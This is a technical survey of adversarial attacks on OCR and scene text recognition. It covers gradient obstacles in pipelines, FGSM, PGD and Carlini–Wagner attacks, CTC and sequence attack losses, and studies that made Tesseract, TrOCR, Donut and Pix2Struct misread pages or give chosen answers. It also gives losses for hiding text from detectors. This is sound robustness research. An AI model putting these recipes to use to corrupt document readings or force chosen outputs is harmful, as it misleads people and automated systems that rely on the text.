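# Adversarial attacks on OCR and scene text recognition through differentiable surrogates

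## How machines read text in images, and where gradients stop

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts text in an image into characters that software can search, copy or process. Firms use it to enter data from scanned documents and to read licence plates, and it supplies the text for many translation and document-sorting programs. Scene text recognition (STR) is the branch of OCR that reads text in photographs of things such as shop fronts, road signs and labels. Nearly all current systems use neural networks. Someone who can work out how an image network's output responds to each pixel can often change that output by altering the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people hardly notice.

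An adversarial attack on OCR changes an image's pixels so that the system misreads the text. The usual method needs a gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the result, but many OCR systems contain steps that gradients can't pass through. For those systems, attackers compute the change on a differentiable stand-in, the surrogate, and hope it also works on the system they want to attack, the target. Whether it does depends a good deal on the steps that turn pixels into text.

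### One sign, from photograph to string

To read the OPEN sign in a photograph of a shop door, a classical OCR system works in stages, each with its own program. The *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), which documents an open-source toolkit, lists four: preprocessing, which turns the image upright and flattens warped pages; text detection; a check of each line's orientation; and recognition.

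The detector finds where the text is. Liao, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Scene Text Detection with Differentiable Binarization*, describe a design that is still in use: the pipeline that *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) takes as its baseline contains a detector of this type. A network gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for belonging to text. Ordinary code then turns this score map into boxes. It compares each score with a fixed threshold of 0.2, keeps the pixels that reach it, and groups neighbouring survivors into connected regions. Each region covers only the core of a word, because the network trained on shrunken outlines, so the code grows the region outward by a distance

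D′ = 1.5 × A′ / L′,

where A′ is the area of the region and L′ its perimeter. If the core of OPEN measures 100 by 20 pixels, the area is 2,000, the perimeter is 240, and the box gains a margin of 12.5 pixels on every side.

The system now cuts the box out of the photograph, straightens the crop into a level strip if the sign hangs at an angle, and sends the strip to the recogniser. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes the recogniser in Tesseract, a popular open-source engine. This recogniser scales the strip to a standard size and passes it through one convolutional layer, which picks up local shapes, and four recurrent layers, which carry context along the line. It outputs one list of probabilities, over 111 possible characters, for every three pixels of width.

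A strip 120 pixels wide gives 40 such lists, which the decoder must turn into the sign's four letters. Models of this family can also output a "blank". The decoder merges repeated characters and then drops the blanks, so O, O, blank, P, E, E, N becomes OPEN. A greedy decoder takes the most probable character at each position (the argmax). Beam search, which Tesseract uses, keeps a fixed number of promising candidates as it moves along the line and returns the one with the highest total probability.

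This division of labour has a drawback. Hamdi, Tamasna and colleagues (2025) point out in *PILOT* that developers optimise localisation and transcription separately, and that an error in localisation carries over into the transcription. If the detector clips the O, the recogniser cannot recover it.

### Reading the page in one model

Generative OCR removes the handover between detector and recognizer. Most of these systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and generate text. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the usual design: a vision encoder converts the image into visual tokens, a projector maps them into the space where a large language model represents words, and the language model generates text conditioned on them. The system in *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (Jiang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) converts a page image to formatted text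 in a single pass. Generative systems can work without a separate detector even when the user wants text locations. PILOT, a small model by Hamdi and colleagues with 155 million parameters, writes box corners as tokens on a 10-pixel grid, in the same stream as the words.

Pipelines are still in use. Jiang and colleagues report the best score (92.81) among end-to-end systems on OmniDocBench v1.5, a benchmark of document pages, but still describe the result as narrowing the gap to strong pipelines. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) presents a two-stage system with 5 million parameters as a rival to models with billions. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) also mentions hybrid systems that pair a light detector with a VLM as recogniser. An attack result on one architecture therefore covers only some of the systems people use.

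### Measuring a small change

Let x be an image with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is an array δ of the same shape such that x′ = x + δ is still a valid image, is close to x, and makes the model give a wrong output. Two measures of closeness are standard, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

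The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a greyscale word crop of 100 by 32 pixels, shifting every pixel by 8 of the 255 grey levels gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.77. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.0 under both. Attack papers mostly limit the L-infinity norm to a perturbation budget ε, written as a fraction such as 8/255 or 16/255. Carlini and Wagner say that neither norm is a perfect measure of what people see.

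An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen output. Targeted attacks on OCR are demanding because, as Song and Shmatikov note, the output must match the chosen string in length and in every character, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to change only one label.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "white-box" for the setting where the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which range from full probabilities to just the text string.

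### The gradient with respect to the pixels, and three ways to use it

A network's loss measures how wrong its output is. Training computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The gradient of the loss J with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ, contains one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. To increase the loss, the attacker brightens pixels with large positive entries and darkens those with negative entries.

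Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct output. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen output and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

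They explain that such small steps suffice because their effects add up across all the inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the step shifts the model's response by ε·m·n. For the word crop above, with ε at 8/255, this is about 100·m. Switching a hundred pixels of average weight between black and white, each in the more harmful direction, would produce the same shift, yet no single pixel has moved by more than about 3 per cent of the full brightness range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to it for the effect to survive.

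Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the rule is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel at grey level 128, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. Four steps upward bring it to 136. A fifth would give 138, and the projection returns it to 136. FGSM is the special case of one step with α equal to ε.

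Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The images were handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, so applying the conjecture to text recognisers is an extrapolation.

Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. They set no budget and look for the smallest change that succeeds:

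minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ a valid image.

The function f is zero or less exactly when the model gives the chosen output. For a classifier, one good choice of f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the chosen class, with negative values set to zero. The constant c balances keeping the change small against getting the chosen output, and a binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The worst candidate tested for f needed three times as much distortion as the best. OCR has no fixed list of classes, so Song and Shmatikov replaced f with a loss over whole character sequences.

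### Where the gradient stops

All of these methods compute ∇ₓJ with the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of the pipeline's steps, working backwards from the loss to the pixels. If the only path between them includes a step whose derivative is zero, the whole gradient is zero.

The detector's network is differentiable, but the fixed threshold of 0.2 applied to its output is not. A pixel with a score of 0.60 becomes a 1, and at 0.55 it still becomes a 1, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.2, where it does not exist. The word "differentiable" in the title of Liao and colleagues' paper refers to training, when they replace the threshold with a steep smooth curve. At inference they go back to the constant 0.2.

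The next step groups pixels above the threshold into connected components and outputs a set of regions. One extra pixel above the threshold can join two words into a single region, so the number of regions jumps directly from two to one.

Cropping blocks gradients only partly. Copying pixels out of a box at integer coordinates leaves their values unchanged, so the gradient of the recogniser's loss reaches the pixels inside the box but not the box's coordinates. An attacker can use that gradient to make OPEN look like another word within that crop, but not to predict whether the same change will shift the crop. If the box then moves by a few pixels, the recogniser receives a different crop from the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

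In the last step of recognition, argmax or beam search selects the characters, and this blocks the gradient. If the probability of O falls from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, the string stays the same. Attackers usually avoid this by defining their loss on the probabilities instead of the string. This is harder in a generative model, where each selected token becomes an input for the next, so the gradient is blocked repeatedly throughout the text. Some systems also sample tokens at random. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), which compares OCR models on editions of ancient Greek texts, found that sampling can give some models a higher average error than greedy decoding. An attacker may also get different strings from the same image.

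Storing an image in a file also blocks gradients, because a stored pixel is normally an integer from 0 to 255, and rounding to an integer has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Rounding also removes small perturbations, so a change of 0.4 grey levels becomes no change. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were small enough for this to matter, so they rounded their results and then repaired any damage by changing one pixel value at a time.

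JPEG compression also rounds. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table, and rounds the result. With a table entry of 10, strengths of 37 and 41 both come back as 40. *FaceGuard* (2021) identifies this rounding, called quantisation, as the only part of JPEG without a usable gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) measured a gradient of exactly zero at every pixel through standard JPEG, and a nonzero gradient at every pixel after the rounding was replaced in the backward computation. Both papers study pictures of faces, but JPEG applies the same arithmetic to a scanned invoice.

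The last obstacle is the service interface, because an online OCR service may return only a string. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, observe that this gives an attacker less information than even a strict black-box attack on a classifier, where the returned label comes from a known, finite list.

### Three obstacles that look alike

"No gradient is available" can describe three quite different situations, and writing on OCR attacks does not always keep them apart.

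Sometimes the gradient stops at a step that has no useful derivative. The gradient through a rounding operation, for example, is zero even if the attacker has the code, the weights and the machine. Athalye and colleagues call this problem "shattered gradients". The remedy is to replace the step with a smooth function.

In another case, the weights are secret. A commercial recogniser could be differentiable from pixels to probabilities, and its owner could easily compute the gradient, but outsiders cannot do so without the weights. Smoothing does not help them. They need a surrogate with different weights, or a method that learns from the service's outputs.

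Some OCR systems, such as Tesseract, run a differentiable model inside code that is not differentiable. Song and Shmatikov loaded Tesseract's published weights into their own copy of the recogniser, built in a framework that computes gradients. They used this copy to make adversarial images, then ran the images through Tesseract itself. They tested 120 pairs of antonyms in 16 fonts. In most fonts Tesseract read over 90 per cent of the words as their opposites, and the lowest figure was 79 per cent, in plain Courier. This is strong evidence that the surrounding code did not undo the perturbations. Because the surrogate and target shared weights, it does not show that the attack transfers to an engine with different weights, and Song and Shmatikov name transferability as a limitation.

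The study by Sun and colleagues shows how easily a model whose gradients are unavailable to an attacker can be confused with one that is non-differentiable. They write that JPEG encoding, tiling, file handling and decoding "break the gradient path" of a deployed model. This is true of the program around the network, but someone with the weights could still differentiate the network itself. They test on DeepSeek-OCR, a generative model with public weights, and choose to act as if they could see only the output string. That is a fair way to imitate a closed service, but it does not make the model non-differentiable.

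The distinction also matters for defenders. A system that resists a gradient attack only because it saves its input as a JPEG has probably gained little robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single 2018 conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven depended on obstructed gradients, and attacks that worked around the obstruction broke six of those completely and the other partially.

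### What an attacker may want

An attack on a reading system can have one of three aims. The first is to make the system misread text. In one of Song and Shmatikov's examples, people see "hire" and Tesseract outputs "fire". The second is to keep the system from finding text. In the pipeline above, the attacker only has to push the detector's scores for the sign below 0.2, because then no region forms and the recogniser never receives a crop. The third is to make the system read text that people do not notice, such as a sentence in what looks like an empty margin. This third aim depends on machine legibility, meaning whether a given system outputs the intended string from an image, regardless of what people see in it.

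In a pipeline, these aims involve different stages. An attacker targets the recogniser to cause a misreading and the detector to hide text. Adding text that people don't notice requires attacking both, because the detector must box a patch that looks empty and the recogniser must then read the intended words in it. In a generative model, all three aims are changes to one output sequence (a substitution, an omission or an insertion), so an attacker can in principle pursue any of them with a single loss on that sequence.

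## Attack losses for text recognisers

A gradient attack needs a single number to increase or decrease. An image classifier provides one directly because it scores every label. A text recogniser instead outputs probabilities for single characters at many positions, and the attacker has to combine them into the probability of a whole string. Training a recogniser requires the same step, so attackers have mostly reused the training losses.

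### Why a string is harder to hit than a label

A classifier's only possible error is to replace one label with another. Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, point out that a text recogniser can also insert or delete characters, so "coat" can become "cost", "coats" or "cot". Tesseract can output 110 different characters, which gives about 1.8 trillion possible six-character strings, and a targeted attack has to make it output one exact string.

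An attacker also doesn't know in advance how to align the new string's letters with the frames, because training data pair an image with its text but do not mark where each letter begins. A loss that requires an O in frame 5 and a P in frame 12 might rule out a slightly different spacing that needs a much smaller perturbation.

The letters also affect one another, because Tesseract's recurrent layers carry information along the line. In Song and Shmatikov's example, an attacker might turn "include" into "exclude" by perturbing only the first two letters, but the same perturbation may not turn "internally" into "externally". An attacker also cannot paste an adversarial word from one document into another, so the attack has to run again for each document.

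All this makes targeted attacks harder but probably makes untargeted ones easier, since one wrong letter anywhere in a ten-letter word is enough.

### The CTC loss

Many recognisers train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that needs no information about where each letter lies. For an image x, the network outputs one list of probabilities per frame. An alignment picks one entry from each list, either a character or the blank, and spells a string t if merging repeats and dropping blanks leaves t. The probability of an alignment is the product of its entries. Many alignments can spell the same string, so the probability of the string is a sum over all of them:

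P(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ yⁱ(aᵢ).

Here a runs over the alignments of t, i runs over the frames, and yⁱ(aᵢ) is the probability of symbol aᵢ in frame i. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum:

L_CTC(x, t) = −log P(t | x).

The sum can have many terms, since OPEN has about 177 million alignments in the 40 frames of the shop sign. An algorithm that moves through the frames from left to right computes the sum without listing them. It uses only sums and products, so the gradient passes through it to every frame and on to the pixels.

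Two frames are enough to show how an attack works. Suppose that the first frame has probabilities of 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for blank, and the second has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Three alignments spell "a": a twice, a then blank, and blank then a. Their probabilities add up to

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The same sum for "b" gives 0.26, so the recogniser outputs "a". A perturbation then changes the first frame's probabilities to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 and leaves the second frame's unchanged.

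| Output | Alignments (– is the blank) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | aa, a–, –a | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| b | bb, b–, –b | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| ab | ab | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| ba | ba | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| nothing | –– | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The output changes to "b". With natural logarithms, the loss for "b" falls from 1.35 to 0.78, and the loss for "a" rises from 0.69 to 1.20. A targeted attack minimises the loss of the chosen string, and an untargeted attack maximises the loss of the true string.

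The gradient also shows where a change has the most effect. At the starting values, moving 0.01 of probability from a to b in the first frame raises P("b") by 0.008, while the same move in the second frame raises it by only 0.004. Other things being equal, the attack therefore concentrates on the pixels that feed the first frame, and the attacker never has to choose an alignment.

A low CTC loss does not guarantee that the recogniser outputs the target string. Suppose an image produces two frames, each giving "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The string "a" then has a total probability of 0.64, but a greedy decoder picks the blank twice and outputs nothing. Beam search can find the "a". An attacker therefore has to check the decoded string.

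### Losses for decoders that write one token at a time

An attention decoder has no frames to merge. It writes the characters in order and, for each one, gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for it. The probability of a string t is a product of conditional probabilities, and the loss is again its negative logarithm:

L(x, t) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Transformer readers use the same formula with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, instead of characters. Each term is the cross-entropy of one token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The end marker that closes the sequence has its own term, so the loss also accounts for the string's length. As with CTC, a targeted attack minimises L(x′, t′) for the chosen string t′, and an untargeted attack maximises L(x′, t) for the true string t.

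With this loss, the attacker fixes the string beforehand and feeds its earlier tokens to the decoder at each position, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through token selection, which would block it. When the model runs normally, though, it continues from its own output, so one early mistake changes the context for every later token.

Summed cross-entropy can also be a misleading measure of an attack's success. Suppose the target has five tokens. If four have a probability of 0.9 and the fifth has 0.3, the loss is 1.63, but the attack fails if another token has a higher probability in the fifth position. If all five have a probability of 0.6, the loss is higher, at 2.55, yet a greedy decoder outputs the target exactly.

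Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, adapted Carlini and Wagner's function f to whole sequences. It works on logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Writing zᵢ(k) for the logit of token k at position i, the targeted form is

Σᵢ max(0, maxₖ≠ₜ′ᵢ zᵢ(k) − zᵢ(t′ᵢ)).

Each term measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score among the other tokens, and it is zero once the target token scores highest. Tokens that already match the target therefore contribute no gradient. The untargeted form uses the true token in place of the target and swaps the two scores, so a term is zero once another token scores higher than the true one.

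In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that their attacks stalled under the ordinary training loss and designed a new loss for Donut, a document-reading model. Its formula is the same margin loss, averaged over the tokens instead of summed. *FLAMA* (2026) applies a margin to each frame, for both scene text and speech recognisers.

### Tesseract: from single words to classifiers

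The first detailed test of a CTC attack on printed text came in 2018. Song and Shmatikov minimised

c · L_CTC(x′, t′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂²,

which follows Carlini and Wagner's formula, with the CTC loss in place of f. For their antonym test, they took word pairs from WordNet, a lexical database, and kept pairs that lay within two to four character edits of each other, depending on length. The success rates of 79 to 97 per cent therefore apply to targets that already resemble the original word. Song and Shmatikov acknowledge this limit and contrast it with attacks on speech recognition, where the attacker can choose any target.

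Tesseract also limits the size of the perturbation, because it returns nothing for an image that looks too noisy. In the antonym test it rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the images in each font. The limit isn't a fixed distance, since Tesseract rejected an image of "implicitly" with a perturbation of L2 norm 2.34, below the antonym test's average of between 2.7 and 3.4.

One misread word can reverse the meaning of a page. In an email about NATO forces from the published Hillary Clinton correspondence, changing two words made Tesseract transcribe a statement that the United States would decrease its troops. In another email, the attack changed a date and a name, and turned "5 minutes" into "50 minutes". These are single demonstrations without a success rate, but 2,207 of the 7,945 emails contain words from the antonym list, so opportunities for this kind of attack are common.

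Song and Shmatikov then passed Tesseract's output to small text classifiers. They first used a greedy search to find word replacements, each within two character edits of the original, that would flip a classifier's label for a film review. Next, they computed images that people would read as the original review but Tesseract would read as the altered one. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 5 per cent on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and from 100 to 0 per cent on longer reviews from IMDB.

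The starting figure of 100 per cent comes from the selection. Each test used 250 reviews that the classifier had judged correctly and for which the replacements had already worked as plain text. The experiment therefore measures how many text attacks still work when delivered through an image, and nearly all did. Reversing the classification of a short review with high confidence required replacing about 30 per cent of its words, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the longer reviews. In one altered short review, "a whole lot of fun" became "a whole lot of junk" and other phrases turned to nonsense. A person reading the OCR output would notice, but in an automated pipeline nobody may read it.

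The results for sorting documents by topic were similar. Tesseract produced the intended texts with 84.8 per cent accuracy, and the classifier put 86.3 per cent of the texts into the attacker's chosen category.

The print-and-scan test gave much weaker evidence. Song and Shmatikov computed an attack on the word "superiority" that allowed for changes of scale, printed it on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. Tesseract read the scan as "inferiority". The perturbation had an L2 norm of 14.3, about five times that of the digital examples, and made the word visibly noisy. They show only this one success and give no success rate. A perturbation has to be large to survive scanning, and Tesseract tends to reject images with large perturbations.

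### Balancing success against visibility

An attacker who adds a distance term to the loss has to choose its weight, λ. A larger λ favours a smaller perturbation. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on CRNN, a recogniser that combines convolutional and recurrent layers and is trained with CTC. For each word image, the target was a common word of the same length. On ICDAR 2013, a standard set of cropped word images, they found the following.

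| Choice of weight | Success | Mean L2 distance | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 99.90% | 3.57 | 1,622 |
| λ = 1 | 88.55% | 1.75 | 527 |
| λ = 10 | 53.38% | 0.44 | 180 |
| Binary search, 3 steps | 100% | 1.64 | 1,532 |
| Binary search, 10 steps | 100% | 1.58 | 2,139 |
| Adaptive | 100% | 2.15 | 480 |

The average distance at λ = 10 is small partly because it excludes failed attacks, and nearly half the attacks failed.

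The adaptive method, which is their own, adjusts the weights along with the pixels. It minimises

D / λ₁² + L_CTC / λ₂² + log λ₁² + T log λ₂² + 1 / λ₂²,

where D is the squared distance and T the number of frames. Without the logarithms, the optimiser could shrink the total just by making λ₁ and λ₂ huge. The logarithms grow with them and make that expensive. To derive the formula, Yuan and colleagues assume that only two alignments of the target carry much probability. This is crude when a short word can have millions, and they defend it by its results.

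Across three benchmarks, the adaptive attack was about three to six times as fast as the three-step binary search and succeeded on at least 99.96 per cent of images, but its perturbations were 8 to 33 per cent larger. The speed matters for defenders who need many adversarial images for training.

Yuan and colleagues also observed how attacks progressed on strings of handwritten digits, using 100 images for each kind of edit. The perturbation first appeared along the edges of digits near the intended change. The alignment there usually settled within 100 iterations, while the rest of the string kept its alignment. The remaining iterations mostly shrank the perturbation, which at first looked like the target digit and later became an abstract pattern. This suggests that targeted attacks take so long because most of the iterations come after the output has already changed, although digits on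 a plain background are an easy case.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, extended the comparison to five recognisers, which they attacked with full access to the weights. CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net use CTC, while RARE and TRBA use attention decoders. They limited the perturbation to 0.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a tenth of the full range, and tested on seven sets of real word images and two synthetic sets.

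Xu and colleagues simplify the losses by dropping the terms for characters that the original and target strings share, which they treat as constant. In the CTC case, for example, they drop the terms for characters after the last change. This is an approximation because the networks use context, so a perturbation can change the probabilities of the shared characters.

In the targeted test, where the attacker chose a string with two characters substituted, the attacks still succeeded at least 99.19 per cent of the time for every recogniser on every dataset. The average number of iterations ranged from 14 to 61. Decoder type does not explain this range, since TRBA and RARE both use attention, but attacks took 34 to 52 iterations on TRBA and only 14 to 27 on RARE. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra iterations for TRBA and STAR-Net to their deeper and more complicated networks.

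Untargeted attacks took fewer iterations, averaging 1.4 to 12.9. On ICDAR 2003, the targeted attack on CRNN succeeded on every image, but the untargeted attack succeeded on only 94.91 per cent. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the true untargeted rate cannot be lower than the targeted one. The missing 5 per cent must come from the loss or the optimiser, and does not measure the recogniser's strength. Xu and colleagues also sent adversarial images to Baidu OCR, a commercial service to which they had no such access.

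### TrOCR: broken lines and exact targets

Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR, a transformer that reads one line of text at a time and outputs word pieces. They used its smallest version, with 62 million parameters, and 1,861 handwriting images from the IAM database. In their opening example, TrOCR reads "not" as "now" in a handwritten "A robot may not injure a human being".

For untargeted attacks, the reported average character error rate (CER) rose above 1 with perturbations too faint to see. A CER above 1 means that correcting the output takes more edits than the true text has characters, usually because the model has added a lot of text. At one setting, TrOCR wrote part of the alphabet and then repeated "k /" in a loop. These results suggest that untargeted attacks nearly always work but do not establish it, because an average CER does not measure how often attacks succeed. If nine lines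 were read perfectly and the tenth had a CER of 10, the average would be 1.

Carlini and Wagner's method did the most damage at small perturbations, but FGSM overtook it at larger ones. Beerens and Higham explain that Carlini and Wagner's margin loss offers no further gain once a token has changed, whereas FGSM uses cross-entropy, which keeps rising as the true token becomes less likely.

The targeted test was much stricter. The attacker had to change one randomly chosen token to the model's tenth most likely alternative and leave the rest of the line intact. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on 25.7 per cent of images, FGSM on 8.5 per cent, and a method that repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the network on 8.4 per cent. The scoring favoured the last two methods because an image counted as a success if the attack worked at any of the sizes tested, while Carlini and Wagner's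 method had only one size per image.

The 25.7 per cent rate does not show that transformers resist targeted attacks better than the older recognisers, where rates approached 100, because the attacks differed in their targets and effort. Song and Shmatikov chose target words that looked like the originals, while the tenth most likely token may look quite different. Beerens and Higham allowed at most 50 iterations and used one fixed weight, whereas the attack on the Tesseract words used 1,000 iterations and Xu and colleagues searched over weights. A stronger attack on TrOCR might well succeed more often.

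The successful perturbations were also very small, with an L2 norm of about 0.3 per cent of the image's norm. On a mostly white line, that is a typical change of less than one grey level. Beerens and Higham fed the unrounded pixel values to the model, so the success rate could be different for images saved in ordinary files.

### Answers from whole documents

In December 2025, Pintore and colleagues published attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that take a page image and a question and write an answer without a separate OCR stage. The attacker knows the weights and the question but can change only the page image. The team rounded the pixels after every step, saved the result to a file and tested it on the unmodified public models.

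The test set had 1,000 invoices with five questions each. The attack tried to replace the first answer with "No Answer". In harder versions, it also tried to replace the other answers with strings such as "Retry" and "I won't tell you". Perturbing the whole page worked on nearly 100 per cent of documents for Pix2Struct and just under 80 per cent for Donut. These rates understate the gap between the models, because the attack on Donut had a budget of 32/255 and 100 steps, compared with 8/255 and 20 steps for Pix2Struct.

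They also confined the change to a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15 per cent of the page's shorter dimension. Within the square, they raised the budget to 96/255, which makes the change visible, though it could pass for a stamp or a watermark. Pix2Struct still gave the chosen answer nearly every time, but the attack's success rate on Donut fell below 20 per cent.

Controlling several answers at once was harder. Some decline is expected, because an attack on two answers counts as a success only if both come out exactly as planned. If each answer succeeded independently 80 per cent of the time, both would succeed 64 per cent of the time. The success rate fell gradually for Pix2Struct but almost to zero for Donut, apparently because it is hard to find a single perturbation that controls Donut's answers to two questions.

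The untargeted rates need more caution. Pintore and colleagues count any answer that differs from the true one as a success. On the clean invoices, Pix2Struct scored 51 per cent and Donut 41 per cent on a similarity measure that gives an exact answer 1 and a partly right answer less, so at most 51 and 41 per cent of their answers were exact. By this definition, the rest would count as successes before any attack. The reported damage to other answers on the same page is low, which is hard to reconcile with so many clean errors, so the actual scoring may have compared answers with the models' own clean answers instead. The targeted results don't have this problem, because a model is unlikely to answer "No Answer" by accident when asked for an invoice total.

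Making a model give a chosen answer also differs from making it produce a chosen transcription. "No Answer" isn't a misreading of any word on the invoice. The attack shows control over what the model writes, whether or not the model misread the page.

### Wrong readings and irrecoverable ones

Xu and colleagues stop an untargeted attack as soon as the output differs from the true text. In their examples, "open" becomes "openn" and "you" becomes "youu". Both count as full successes, although a spell-checker would correct them. Another example also adds one character, changing "2000" to "21000", but a spell-checker could not correct this error because both are valid numbers.

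The number of wrong characters is therefore a poor measure of whether a reader can recover the original text from the output. A reader can work out the original word from "Openn", but can't tell from "fire" alone that the original was "hire", because both are words. The rest of the sentence may reveal the error. In 2018 Song and Shmatikov knew of no automated system that could check whether a text makes sense. Language models can now do much of that checking, but they have little evidence of an error when an attack changes a date or an amount on an invoice.

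Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Irreversible Attack* that existing attacks make scene text recognisers misread only a few characters, so a dictionary or a language model can easily restore the word. They therefore attack every character in the image.

The ordinary losses don't encourage an attack to damage every letter. Suppose the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.99 to three letters of a four-letter word and 0.0001 to the other. The cross-entropy of the true word is 9.24, compared with 9.21 if all four letters have a probability of 0.1. An attack therefore raises the loss about as much by ruining one letter as by damaging all four, and ruining one is usually easier.

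Li and colleagues call the resulting problem attack pixel concentration. They split the overall objective into smaller ones and search for solutions by evolving several populations of candidate perturbations in parallel. Changes found separately can interfere with each other when combined in one image, as one would expect from networks that use context, so they add a scoring function to correct for this. They report better results than earlier methods on recent recognisers.

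Their claim about existing attacks is too broad if it includes white-box targeted ones. Yuan and colleagues had already made CRNN read "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS", a word of the same length with no letter in the same place, so dictionary correction could not recover the original. The untargeted attacks on TrOCR also turned whole lines into nonsense. A white-box attacker can also easily counter concentration with the untargeted margin loss, in which tokens that are already wrong contribute nothing, so further progress has to come from tokens that are still right.

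An attack on every character would add more where the attacker has no access to gradients. Li and colleagues do not specify in their abstract what access to the model their method assumes. Evolutionary searches generally rank candidate images by the model's output scores and need neither weights nor gradients, so theirs would be a black-box attack, provided that the target returns scores as well as text.

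## Text detectors: hiding text or making it found

An attack on the detector can hide text from the recogniser or make the detector send the recogniser a patch that looks empty. Both attacks target the scores that the detector's network produces before any code draws a box.

### From scores to boxes

DBNet, the detector by Liao and colleagues, outputs one text score per pixel. *EAST* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that outputs geometry as well as a score. In one version, the network estimates each pixel's distances to the four edges of the surrounding word's box and the angle of that box, so each pixel proposes a complete box. Code then discards proposals that score below a threshold and merges the remaining ones that overlap.

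*Character Region Awareness for Text Detection* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces CRAFT, which locates single characters and the links between them. For each pixel, its network outputs a region score, the probability that the pixel is the centre of a character, and an affinity score, the probability that it is the centre of the space between two neighbouring characters. A pixel counts as text if either score exceeds its own threshold. Code then groups these pixels into connected components and draws the smallest rotated rectangle around each.

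To hide a word from CRAFT, an attacker therefore has to lower the scores in both maps, because high affinity scores between the letters could still produce boxes. Lowering only the affinity scores might split OPEN into single letters. Raising them in the space between two words can join the words into one region. EAST can make a similar mistake without any attack. *TextBoxes++* (2018) points out that if EAST's score map marks the gap between two close words as text, the words become hard to separate. The TextBoxes++ detector avoids this by adjusting the coordinates of preset boxes directly.

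### Losses for hiding and revealing text

Baek and colleagues train CRAFT by comparing its two maps with target maps, which have a smooth peak at the centre of each character and each gap. An attacker can use the same comparison but change the pixels instead of the weights:

L(x′) = Σₚ [(Sᵣ(p) − Sᵣ*(p))² + (Sₐ(p) − Sₐ*(p))²].

Here p runs over the pixels, Sᵣ and Sₐ are the region and affinity scores for the altered image x′, and the starred maps are the targets. To hide text, the attacker sets both targets to zero:

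L_hide(x′) = Σₚ [Sᵣ(p)² + Sₐ(p)²].

To make faint text found, the attacker minimises L with the maps that the same word would produce in clear print as targets. For a detector with a single score map P, cross-entropy over the text region R gives a similar pair of losses:

L_hide(x′) = −Σₚ log(1 − P(p)), L_find(x′) = −Σₚ log P(p), with p in R.

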